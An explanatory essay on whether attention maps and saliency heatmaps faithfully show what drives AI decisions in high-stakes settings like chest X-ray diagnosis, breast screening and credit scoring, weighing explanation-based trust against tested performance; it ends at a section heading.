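# Can human-understandable explanations of a model's attention support trust in high-stakes AI decisions?

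## What does an explanation of a model's attention show?

An explanation of a model's attention marks the parts of an input that contributed to the model's answer. For an image, it is usually a heatmap, a layer of colour that is brightest where the scores are highest. For a text, it is a set of highlighted words. These displays are part of explainable AI, the branch of machine learning concerned with making how models work understandable to people. The standard example is a program that reads chest X-rays.

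In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) described a neural network that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia and a heatmap of the areas most indicative of the disease. The images came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. They compared the network with four radiologists on 420 images kept out of training, using the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both scores are low, but pneumonia is often hard to identify on an X-ray, and radiologists disagree about it.

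More than a million adults a year go to hospital with pneumonia in the United States, and around 50,000 die. A missed case may go untreated, and a false alarm may send a healthy person for treatment. Diagnosing pneumonia is therefore a high-stakes decision. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term for predictions that deeply affect human lives, including those in medicine, bail and parole. Machine learning developed through tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where good average performance is enough. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that in high-stakes work even one false positive or false negative may be too many.

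A doctor using a system like CheXNet wants to understand its answer for a particular X-ray. The heatmap is meant to help, on the assumption that a reader will notice when the bright area is in the wrong place. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) describe this assumption and show how many errors a reader might have to catch. They trained two classifiers on ChestX-ray14, one with the same 121-layer design as CheXNet, and ran both on X-rays from the training hospital and from sites in California and Hanoi. Depending on the model and the site, between 47% and 66% of the findings that the classifiers flagged were false positives.

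### How attention works

Attention is a calculation inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models and many image models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with very few changes. Its vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and processes the patches the way a language model processes words. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, the size CheXNet takes, gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The model adds one more vector, the classification token, which starts with no image content. Each layer adds information from the patches to this token, and the model computes its answer from the token's final state.

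Attention does the gathering. From every vector the model computes three others, by multiplying it with three matrices that it learned in training:

- the query, which determines what a position draws on;
- the key, which determines how strongly other positions draw on this one;
- the value, which is the content that passes along if they do.

To update the classification token, the model computes the dot product of the token's query and each patch's key by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives one score per patch. The model divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in a key, because long vectors otherwise produce very large scores, which make training difficult. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 entries, so they divided by 8.

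A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are all positive and sum to 1:

weight of patch i = e^(score i) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + … + e^(score n))

Finally the model multiplies each patch's value by its weight and adds up the products. For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V and with d for the length of a key, the whole operation is

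Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose there are only three patches: one over a rib, one over a cloudy area of lung, and one at the border of the film. After the division, their scores are 2, 1 and 0. To keep the arithmetic short, let each value be a single number instead of a vector.

| Patch | Score | e^score | Attention weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
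| Rib | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| Lung | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 3 | 0.735 |
| Border | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.090 |

The output is about 0.89. A heatmap of the attention weights would be brightest over the rib patch, which has two thirds of the total weight. But each patch's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value, and the rib patch's value is close to zero, so it contributes the least of the three. The lung patch contributes more than four fifths of the output.

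With real vectors, the same thing happens because their lengths differ. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much to the sum as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the effect in BERT, a Google language model, on 992 Wikipedia passages. The marker that BERT's input format places between two paragraphs had remarkably large weights, which had puzzled earlier researchers, but its value vectors were so short that it contributed little. The three-patch example exaggerates the usual case, since the vectors in BERT were typically within about 22% of their average length. The weight is less misleading about the contribution of ordinary words than about that of such markers.

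A transformer performs this calculation many times. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are copies of the mechanism with their own learned matrices, so each head can weight the same patches differently. The layer combines the heads' outputs, adds them to each position's existing values, and passes the result through a small network before the next layer. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer and 6 layers in the part that processes the input. The smallest vision transformer in the 2020 paper has 12 layers of 12 heads. With 196 patches and the classification token, each head produces 197 × 197 weights, so a single X-ray produces roughly 5.6 million attention weights in total.

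An attention map shows only a selection or summary of the model's 5.6 million attention weights, because nobody can inspect them all. A common map uses only the last layer and shows the weights from the classification token to the patches. Attention rollout instead multiplies the weights through all the layers. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a study of medical vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text), averages the weights over all heads in layers 10 to 20. As Bastings and Filippova (2020) stress in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, the vector at a patch's position in the later layers already contains information from other patches, so a large weight on the lung position in layer 12 does not correspond exactly to a large weight on the lung's pixels.

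### Attention weights and saliency maps

CheXNet is a convolutional network, an older design that slides small filters across the image, and has no attention weights. Its heatmap is a class activation map, a weighted sum of the patterns that the last filters detect. This is a type of saliency map, which gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the answer.

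A transformer computes its attention weights while producing its answer and could not produce the answer without them, whereas a saliency map is a post hoc explanation. It comes from running a separate procedure on the finished model, such as measuring how sensitive the output is to each pixel. In the notation of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the model is a function f, the input x has d parts, and the procedure returns d numbers that divide the credit for f(x) among those parts. Dozens of such procedures exist, and every one depends on assumptions about what it means for a part to be absent.

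Attention weights are real quantities in the model's own computation, which is a clear advantage. But an attention map is not specific to any particular answer, a drawback that most saliency methods avoid. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) separates its explanation methods on this point, using a model that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. For each scan, attention from the last layer gives the same map for all three answers, while Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method, can give a different map for each. In practice, the maps for different answers may still look alike. Rudin reproduces a photograph of a dog with the evidence for "Siberian husky" beside the evidence for "transverse flute", and the two heatmaps are nearly the same. She concludes that a saliency map can show where in the image a network finds its information but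 not what the network does with it.

People often describe both attention weights and saliency maps as "what the model looked at", and researchers also mix up the terms. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026), which presents a chest X-ray model trained partly on radiologists' eye movements, labels its Grad-CAM output "attention maps". Rudin's husky figure also uses the label "attention maps", while her text calls them saliency maps. The distinction matters when citing evidence, because a finding that attention weights mislead is not direct evidence about Grad-CAM, or vice versa. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention might also make models more interpretable. The literature on whether it does has since grown large enough that Bibal, Cardon and colleagues wrote an introduction to it, *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022).

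### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if it looks reasonable to a person, and faithful if it reflects what actually drove the model's answer. A heatmap over a diseased lung, for example, is plausible but may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers in language processing kept confusing the two, and their distinction is now standard.

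Suppose an X-ray model has learned that images with a certain hospital's marking in the corner usually show pneumonia, because that hospital treats the sickest patients. The marking is a shortcut, meaning it predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. If the model answers "pneumonia" because of the marking while the heatmap highlights the lower left lung, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A heatmap that highlighted the corner would be faithful, but a radiologist would find it absurd. Poolpol and colleagues describe both mismatches for breast scans. A heatmap can highlight a lesion even though changing that region barely affects the prediction, or it can be faithful to a model that relies on something of no clinical interest.

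The absurd-looking heatmap is the useful one here because it exposes a fault that the reassuring one hides. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. Rudin shows how one could arise even from an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a simpler model built to imitate one of these models could do so fairly accurately with a rule about race, and would then give the wrong reason for the predictions.

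People therefore cannot establish that a heatmap is faithful by judging whether it makes sense. They would need to know how the model reached its answer, and someone who already knew that would not need the heatmap. Helping users make better decisions does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

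Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task and range of inputs. A method may also do well on one test of faithfulness and fail another, as Angie Boggust, a graduate student at MIT, notes in MIT EECS's *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models*.

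### One answer or the whole model

The heatmap beside an X-ray explains one of the model's answers. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls this a local explanation, and calls an explanation of the model's overall decision logic global. The survey places explanations of a single class between the two. One example would be an explanation of what the model generally responds to when it reports a collapsed lung.

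A doctor treating a patient needs a local explanation, which covers a single decision. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system, or an auditor checking whether a bank's credit model ever penalises people for their postcode, needs a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves across new cases. Rudin gives an example of a model that needs no separate global explanation because it consists entirely of three if-then rules. The rules use only age and the number of past crimes, and they predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that takes more than 130 inputs.

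Heatmaps of individual predictions do not provide a global explanation of the model. Even if a thousand heatmaps all highlight the lungs, the model could still respond to a corner marking on the next X-ray. Researchers can get somewhat closer to a global explanation by averaging. Bastings and Filippova describe a procedure for text in which researchers erase a word from every example that contains it and average the changes in the output. This measures the word's importance across the dataset but does not show the rule by which the model uses it.

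### Rank correlation and the occlusion test

Checking whether a heatmap is faithful takes some independent measure of what mattered, and a way to compare the two.

The usual comparison is a rank correlation, most often Spearman's, written ρ. It ignores the size of the scores and compares only their order, which is convenient when one list contains attention weights and the other contains changes in a probability. A value of 1 means that both lists put the parts in the same order, −1 means exactly opposite orders, and a value near 0 means that knowing one order is no help in guessing the other. When there are no ties, the formula is

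ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of parts. In the three-patch example the attention weights rank the rib first, the lung second and the border third. The contributions rank the lung first, the border second and the rib third. The rank differences are 2 for the rib and 1 for each of the others, their squares sum to 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Three patches are far too few for the number to mean much, but the calculation is the same for three hundred. Kobayashi and colleagues used it on BERT's separator marker and found a correlation of −0.69 between the attention weight and the length of the vector it multiplied: where the weight was large, the vector tended to be short. For ordinary words the figure was −0.06. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six saliency methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between two explanations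 of the same prediction was below 0.5.

For the independent measure, researchers mostly use the occlusion test. They hide one part of the input, run the model again, and record how far the output moves:

importance of part i = f(x) − f(x with part i hidden)

Here f is often the model's confidence, a number for how sure it is of its answer. If covering the lower left lung with a grey square lowers the confidence in "pneumonia" from 0.90 to 0.40, that area mattered to the answer, whereas a drop to 0.89 would mean it hardly mattered. Sadanandan and Behzadan divide each X-ray into a 16 by 16 grid and grey out the 256 patches one at a time, which takes 257 runs of the model per image, including one on the untouched original. This produces a map of how much each patch affected the answer, which can be compared with the attention map. For the basic version of MedGemma, a medical vision-language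 model, the rank correlation between the two maps was −0.098, so ranking the patches by attention weight gave almost no information about which ones mattered.

A related version, the deletion test, hides parts cumulatively. The researcher removes patches in the order the heatmap ranks them, highest first, and plots the model's confidence as the image disappears. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should drop early, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from an empty image and puts the patches back. For text, Sun describes two measures based on the same principle. Comprehensiveness is how much confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is how well the prediction holds when only those words remain.

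The main strength of these tests is that they intervene on the model instead of asking people for their impressions. Their main weakness is that something has to replace the part of the image that is removed. A chest X-ray with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may drop because the image is strange and not because the evidence has gone. Poolpol and colleagues found that the result can depend heavily on how patches are removed. When they removed patches from the model's calculation altogether, deleting in the order given by Grad-CAM left an area of 0.336, against 0.512 for a random order, which is a clear win for the heatmap. When they painted the same patches black instead, the areas were 0.347 and 0.355, so this change alone made one of the best methods in the study look barely better than chance.

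Occluding one part of an image at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. If pneumonia clouds both lungs and either lung is enough for the model to reach its answer, covering only one does not change the answer, so both lungs score near zero. A low score in an occlusion map therefore shows that the model could do without that part when the rest of the image was visible, but not that the model did not use it.

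## Why would seeing a model's reasons justify trusting it?

A hospital choosing an X-ray classifier usually has a test score, such as the share of test images the classifier got right. The case for explanations begins with what that score can hide. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the best-known version of this case in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and people still cite their experiments in support of it. They considered both whether to act on a particular prediction and whether to use a model at all. For a particular prediction, they imagined a program that diagnoses flu and lists its reasons. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, and the lack of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare these reasons with what is known about flu, which wouldn't be possible if the program gave only the diagnosis.

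### The argument from right reasons

The argument has four premises:

1. A model can score well on test data by relying on a shortcut, so a high score does not show that it will do well elsewhere.
2. An explanation shows which parts of the input drove the model's answers.
3. A person who knows the subject can judge whether those are the right parts.
4. A model that relies on the right parts will keep working in new settings, and a model that relies on a shortcut will fail where the shortcut breaks.

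If all four are true, someone who has studied the explanations can predict where the model will be reliable. This gives them a reason to trust or distrust it that the test score does not provide.

Test scores mislead when the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data. This happens often, because developers commonly collect one dataset and hold back part of it for testing. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome. A model could use the number to score well on the held-back patients and would be useless on new ones. They also recreated the problem by adding ten meaningless features to a set of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other, but in the final test data it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of models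 until the two validation scores were within 0.1% of each other while the final test scores differed by at least 5%, so nobody could have picked the better model from the validation scores. It is hard to dispute that ordinary test sets can mislead in this way, but a test on data without the shortcut would expose the bad model without any need for an explanation.

The second premise holds only if the explanation is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explanations help people if they are faithful and intelligible. They asked only for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question. Even then, some reasons cannot be expressed in the explanation's format. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no choice of image patches can explain because the tint is everywhere. An X-ray model that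 responded to the overall exposure of the film would have the same problem, and its heatmap would still be brighter in some places than in others.

To judge a model's reasons, a person needs to know the subject and be able to take in the whole explanation. Nobody can take in hundreds of contributing features, even if the screen shows every weight. An explanation that highlights a patient's ID number is easy to judge, but one that highlights the heart is harder. As with Rudin's husky, the heatmap could look the same whether the model measured the heart correctly or mistook its shadow for something else.

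Inferring future success from right reasons is the least secure step, because a person has to extrapolate from a few explained cases to thousands of others. Because people have limited patience, Ribeiro and colleagues designed a procedure that picks a small, varied set of cases covering the features that matter most often. A model can also have sensible reasons for a wrong answer. When Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, the explanation highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this should increase trust in the network, because the mistake was reasonable. Perhaps it should for someone deciding whether to use the network at all, but it would also have given someone who had to act on that one answer a plausible reason to believe the guitar was electric.

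### The newsgroup and husky experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the argument with their method LIME, which hides random parts of an input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the answer. In one set of experiments, a classifier had to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts to internet discussion groups. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the researchers removed the message headers, the classifier used the names of people who posted often.

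To find out how much this mattered, they collected 819 web pages for each of the two classes and tested the original classifier and a second one on them. They had trained the second on messages from which they had deleted many of the features that would not carry over to other texts.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back newsgroup messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
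| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by test score would have chosen the original classifier. But it had learned very little that was useful outside the newsgroups, since guessing would score 50% on the web pages.

The researchers then used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to recruit people who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Participants saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with at most six words highlighted in each of six documents, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. In all four versions of the study, each with 100 people, participants were good at picking the better classifier. No group saw the documents without explanations, so the study shows only that people with explanations do better than a rule of taking the higher test score, which is easier to beat than people's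 unaided judgement. However, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes and never noticed the underlying problem.

A follow-up experiment is arguably better evidence, because its outcome did not depend on anyone's opinion of a model. Ten workers looked at explanations from the worse classifier and marked words that seemed irrelevant to the topic. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier, and passed the results to new workers for two more rounds, ending with 250 classifiers. Each chain of three workers took just under 11 minutes in total. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know the pages existed. All four premises seem to have held here: the explanations exposed the shortcut, ordinary people could see that "Host" was a bad reason, and removing such reasons made the classifier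 work better elsewhere.

In a better-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the questions again.

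Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 3 did. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, so at least one student mentioned the cue and still trusted the classifier.

The conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The researchers had planted the flaw, the snow filled a large part of the picture, and everyone knows that snow is not part of a wolf. The students had studied this kind of fault, and nearly half of them suspected the snow before they saw any explanation. There was no comparison group, so the repeated questions may themselves have hinted that something was wrong. The study also included no good classifier, so trust might have fallen simply because explanations make people more suspicious of any model. The experiment does show that an explanation can expose a large, visible and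 familiar shortcut to people who know what a shortcut is. A hospital's marking in the corner of an X-ray is somewhat like the snow, but the experiment doesn't show that people would notice a model relying on a slight difference in how two scanners render soft tissue.

### When trust is warranted

A fall in trust is an improvement only if the model deserved less trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) makes this idea precise, drawing on sociologists' accounts of trust between people. On its definition, a person trusts a model if they believe it will keep to some contract and accept being vulnerable if it does not. A contract is any behaviour the person expects, such as giving correct answers, protecting private data or treating people of different races alike. Trust also requires that something be at risk. A loan officer who uses a credit score risks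 lending to someone who will default, and an applicant risks a refusal or a higher interest rate than she deserves.

A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and Miller illustrate the difference with a well-designed interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both accurate models and attractive interfaces, so a user who trusts a product for its interface will often be right. But if someone secretly damaged the model, the user would trust it just as much. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even while the model works well. Distrust is likewise warranted if the model's inability to keep the contract causes it.

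This definition leads to a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change how trustworthy the model really is, for instance by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The size of the change in trust indicates how much of that trust was warranted. By this standard, the husky study is incomplete, because it changed the explanation but used the same bad model throughout. Jacovi and Miller would also object that nobody had anything to lose if the classifier confused a husky with a wolf. They argue that simply asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

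Jacovi and Miller insist that the contract, meaning what the model is trusted to do, be explicit, because an explanation can support trust in one contract and be irrelevant to another. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct means knowing which of its answers are likely to be correct. Suppose a model that answers yes or no is right on 90% of scans from one machine and 10% of scans from another, and a clinic uses both machines equally. Its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. An explanation that revealed this pattern would not change the accuracy, but the clinic could then rely on the model for the first machine and ignore it for the second.

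Researchers who study automation had similar concerns long before current AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces them to the 1980s, when early users of computer advice followed it even when it was clearly wrong, while in some accidents operators had ignored systems they should have believed. Researchers came to aim for calibration, which means that a person's trust matches what the system can do. In a 1994 experiment that the review describes, information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Because people's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it, studies can't use a measure of one as a measure of the other.

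According to Jacovi and Miller, warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its behaviour. They call trust from reasoning intrinsic, and compare it to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. Trust from behaviour is extrinsic, like trusting a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The argument from right reasons is an argument for intrinsic trust, which requires that the user understand how the model really reached its answer and that this process match the user's existing idea of good reasoning.

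People can gain intrinsic trust only if they have prior beliefs to compare with the model's reasoning. A layperson may easily follow a small decision tree, but if the task requires expert knowledge, they have nothing to compare it with. A radiologist might gain intrinsic trust from a faithful heatmap of a pneumonia diagnosis, but the patient usually could not. Sometimes a little knowledge is enough, since someone who knows only that the number of commas in a text is irrelevant to its topic can still reject a classifier that counts commas. Experts can also lack the knowledge they need. If a model detects disease from patterns that radiologists have never learned to see, they cannot tell from their training whether a bright area in an unexpected place is a newly discovered sign of disease or a shortcut.

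Extrinsic trust depends on a good evaluation, not on a view about what good reasoning is. The test cases have to resemble the cases the model will later be used on, and the measure has to match the contract. Patients can also gain extrinsic trust through an expert who has examined the system, if they have reason to trust the expert.

### Trust from tested performance

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argued that behaviour is all that matters and that interpretability, the ability to understand a model's inner workings, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. A trained model is a function that returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. It has no intentions to worry about, at least apart from those of the people who deploy it. Trusting it therefore means expecting it to do well on a contract, which Shen defines by the data the model will meet, the tasks it must perform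 and a standard of success. How far the model deserves trust is then a probability:

P(the model meets the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

Someone who can run the model freely can gather this evidence directly by testing it on the relevant kind of data. Shen concludes that nobody needs to see inside the model. People already trust pacemakers and electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and gamblers bet on chess players whose thinking they can't follow.

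Shen argues that seeing inside a model is not enough either, because larger systems are harder to understand. A programmer can trust a short program after reading it, but good practice requires testing a long one, and nobody can determine how some programs will behave without running them. Scientists likewise do not accept a theoretical argument as a substitute for an experiment.

The claim that running the model is sufficient is close to true by definition, but it assumes that the tester has the right data, which is the hard part. A hospital, for example, does not have scans of next year's patients. Shen concedes that the effort can be enormous and that, without data from the contract, people have to infer the model's behaviour from whatever other evidence they can find. Such inferences can be wrong. Developers tested early medical models on one hospital's data and mistakenly concluded that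 the models would perform well at another.

Much of the case for relying on tested performance comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood, but they had good evidence that both drugs worked. Plausible explanations, by contrast, have led to serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers expected large doses of beta-carotene and retinyl palmitate, a form of vitamin A, to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate. Theories are still useful because they tell researchers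 which treatments to try, but these examples show that experts can find a reason convincing and be wrong, which is a problem for any argument that relies on a person recognising the right reasons.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, gave this position a philosophical basis that they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. The doctor does not have to follow the calculation but does need evidence that the program is reliable, which they divide into four kinds:

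- checks of its results against known solutions and experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core of the model or an incidental simplification;
- a history of successes and failures in use;
- the judgement of experts.

They also criticize the explanations themselves. A heatmap comes from a second program, which is usually as opaque to the doctor as the model. The doctor has an appealing picture and an unjustified belief that it shows what the model did. To justify that belief, someone would have to explain the second program, and that explanation would need its own justification, and so on.

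This objection defeats only the idea that a picture justifies trust just by being understandable. Testing can also justify trusting an explanation method, and by Durán and Jongsma's own standard, a method that passed enough tests would be reliable without anyone having to see inside it. An occlusion test is one such test, whatever its faults. Durán and Jongsma also accept transparency as a further indicator of reliability. At one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument.

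They also don't think that a reliable result settles what a doctor should do. A program might correctly detect that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects, and both could say they were putting safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of this reasoning compelling but still saw reasons for fear. A heatmap would not obviously help in the sepsis case, because the doctors disagree about how to weigh the risks, not about what the program detected.

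### A trial of AI in breast screening

The recent MASAI trial in Sweden is a strong example of how tested performance can support trust in AI. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

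The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. They tend to be aggressive, and their frequency is a central measure of how well a screening programme works. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the results:

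| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, meaning that it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, and plausible values ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher, which is just inside the limit. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial, but the difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The gain in sensitivity is better supported. The university also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method.

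None of these outcomes depends on anyone knowing why the system gave a particular score. A health authority that cares about missed cancers, false alarms and workload now has direct evidence on all three, and sensible-looking heatmaps would add little. Jacovi and Miller call trust based on this kind of evidence extrinsic, and the evaluation here is unusually good. However, the trial does not quite show that radiologists can do without visual aids, because the system marked suspicious areas for them. Screening in the AI group used both the triage and the marks, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

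The evidence is also limited to the setting of the trial, which tested an AI system together with Swedish radiologists in a programme that invites women aged 40 to 74. The trial did not test the system on its own, in another country or after a major update.

### What testing leaves open

Defenders of explanations can reply that no trial covers every setting where people will use a model. The Swedish trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and the last participants completed follow-up in late 2025. Few systems will get an evaluation like that, and many will change before it ends. A hospital with different scanners must still decide whether an existing result applies to its patients. The two chest X-ray classifiers that Chapagai and colleagues moved between hospitals show that this is a real difficulty.

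Explanations can help because they may reveal something general about a model from very little data. A person who learns that a classifier detects snow can predict its mistakes on new photographs. Shen accepts this as a real benefit of interpretability. Another benefit Shen lists is that interpretability is useful when people cannot yet say exactly what they want from a model. For example, someone may see that a model is unfair before settling on a definition of fairness.

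Shen adds that explanations are much better at revealing faults than at showing that a model is sound. If an image classifier uses spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, it will probably fail on chocolate sauce without a spoon. But even dozens of findings that a model attends to the right things do not establish that it will perform well. The fourth premise of the argument is therefore stronger as a claim about distrust than as a claim about trust. Both of Ribeiro and colleagues' main experiments concern bad classifiers, so they support only the claim about distrust. A hospital that wants reassurance about a good model needs evidence for the claim about trust.

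A hospital that is unsure whether the model works with its scanners can also collect a few hundred of its own scans, have radiologists label them and measure the model's accuracy. This is usually stronger evidence than heatmaps. The case for explanations is strongest when labelled scans are scarce, as with a rare disease, or when a shortcut is so common in the local data that a local test would miss it too.

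Two other replies start from the people who use the systems. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that favouring interpretability over accuracy is a "lethal prejudice" because patients may die of the additional errors. It points out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. Designers have a practical reason to care about this preference, since an accurate system can't help patients if doctors ignore it. But the preference does not show that the doctors' trust would be warranted. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes the more ambitious claim that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Experiments can test this claim because it is about outcomes.

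Accuracy also leaves out what a system's users may owe the people it affects. If a lender's model is right about 99 applicants in 100, the applicant it wrongly rejects still has an interest in knowing why and in showing that the model was mistaken. She needs to understand her own case well enough to contest it, even if she can't predict how the model will treat other people.

European law gives some protection to this interest. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as insufficient. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, required Dun & Bradstreet to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she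 could understand which of her data it had used and how. It might do so by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, but simply handing over the algorithm would not be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in a decision with a significant adverse effect on someone. It covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the main duties for those systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement may not apply to it.

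A legal right to reasons still depends on the reasons being true. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave certain data about her equal weight, and the information it supplied showed that she had very good credit standing. But its actual profiling had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that the explanation did not match the facts, and noted that the right would be useless if companies could supply false information. An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive the formula and her own values in it. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

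## Do attention weights show what drove the answer?

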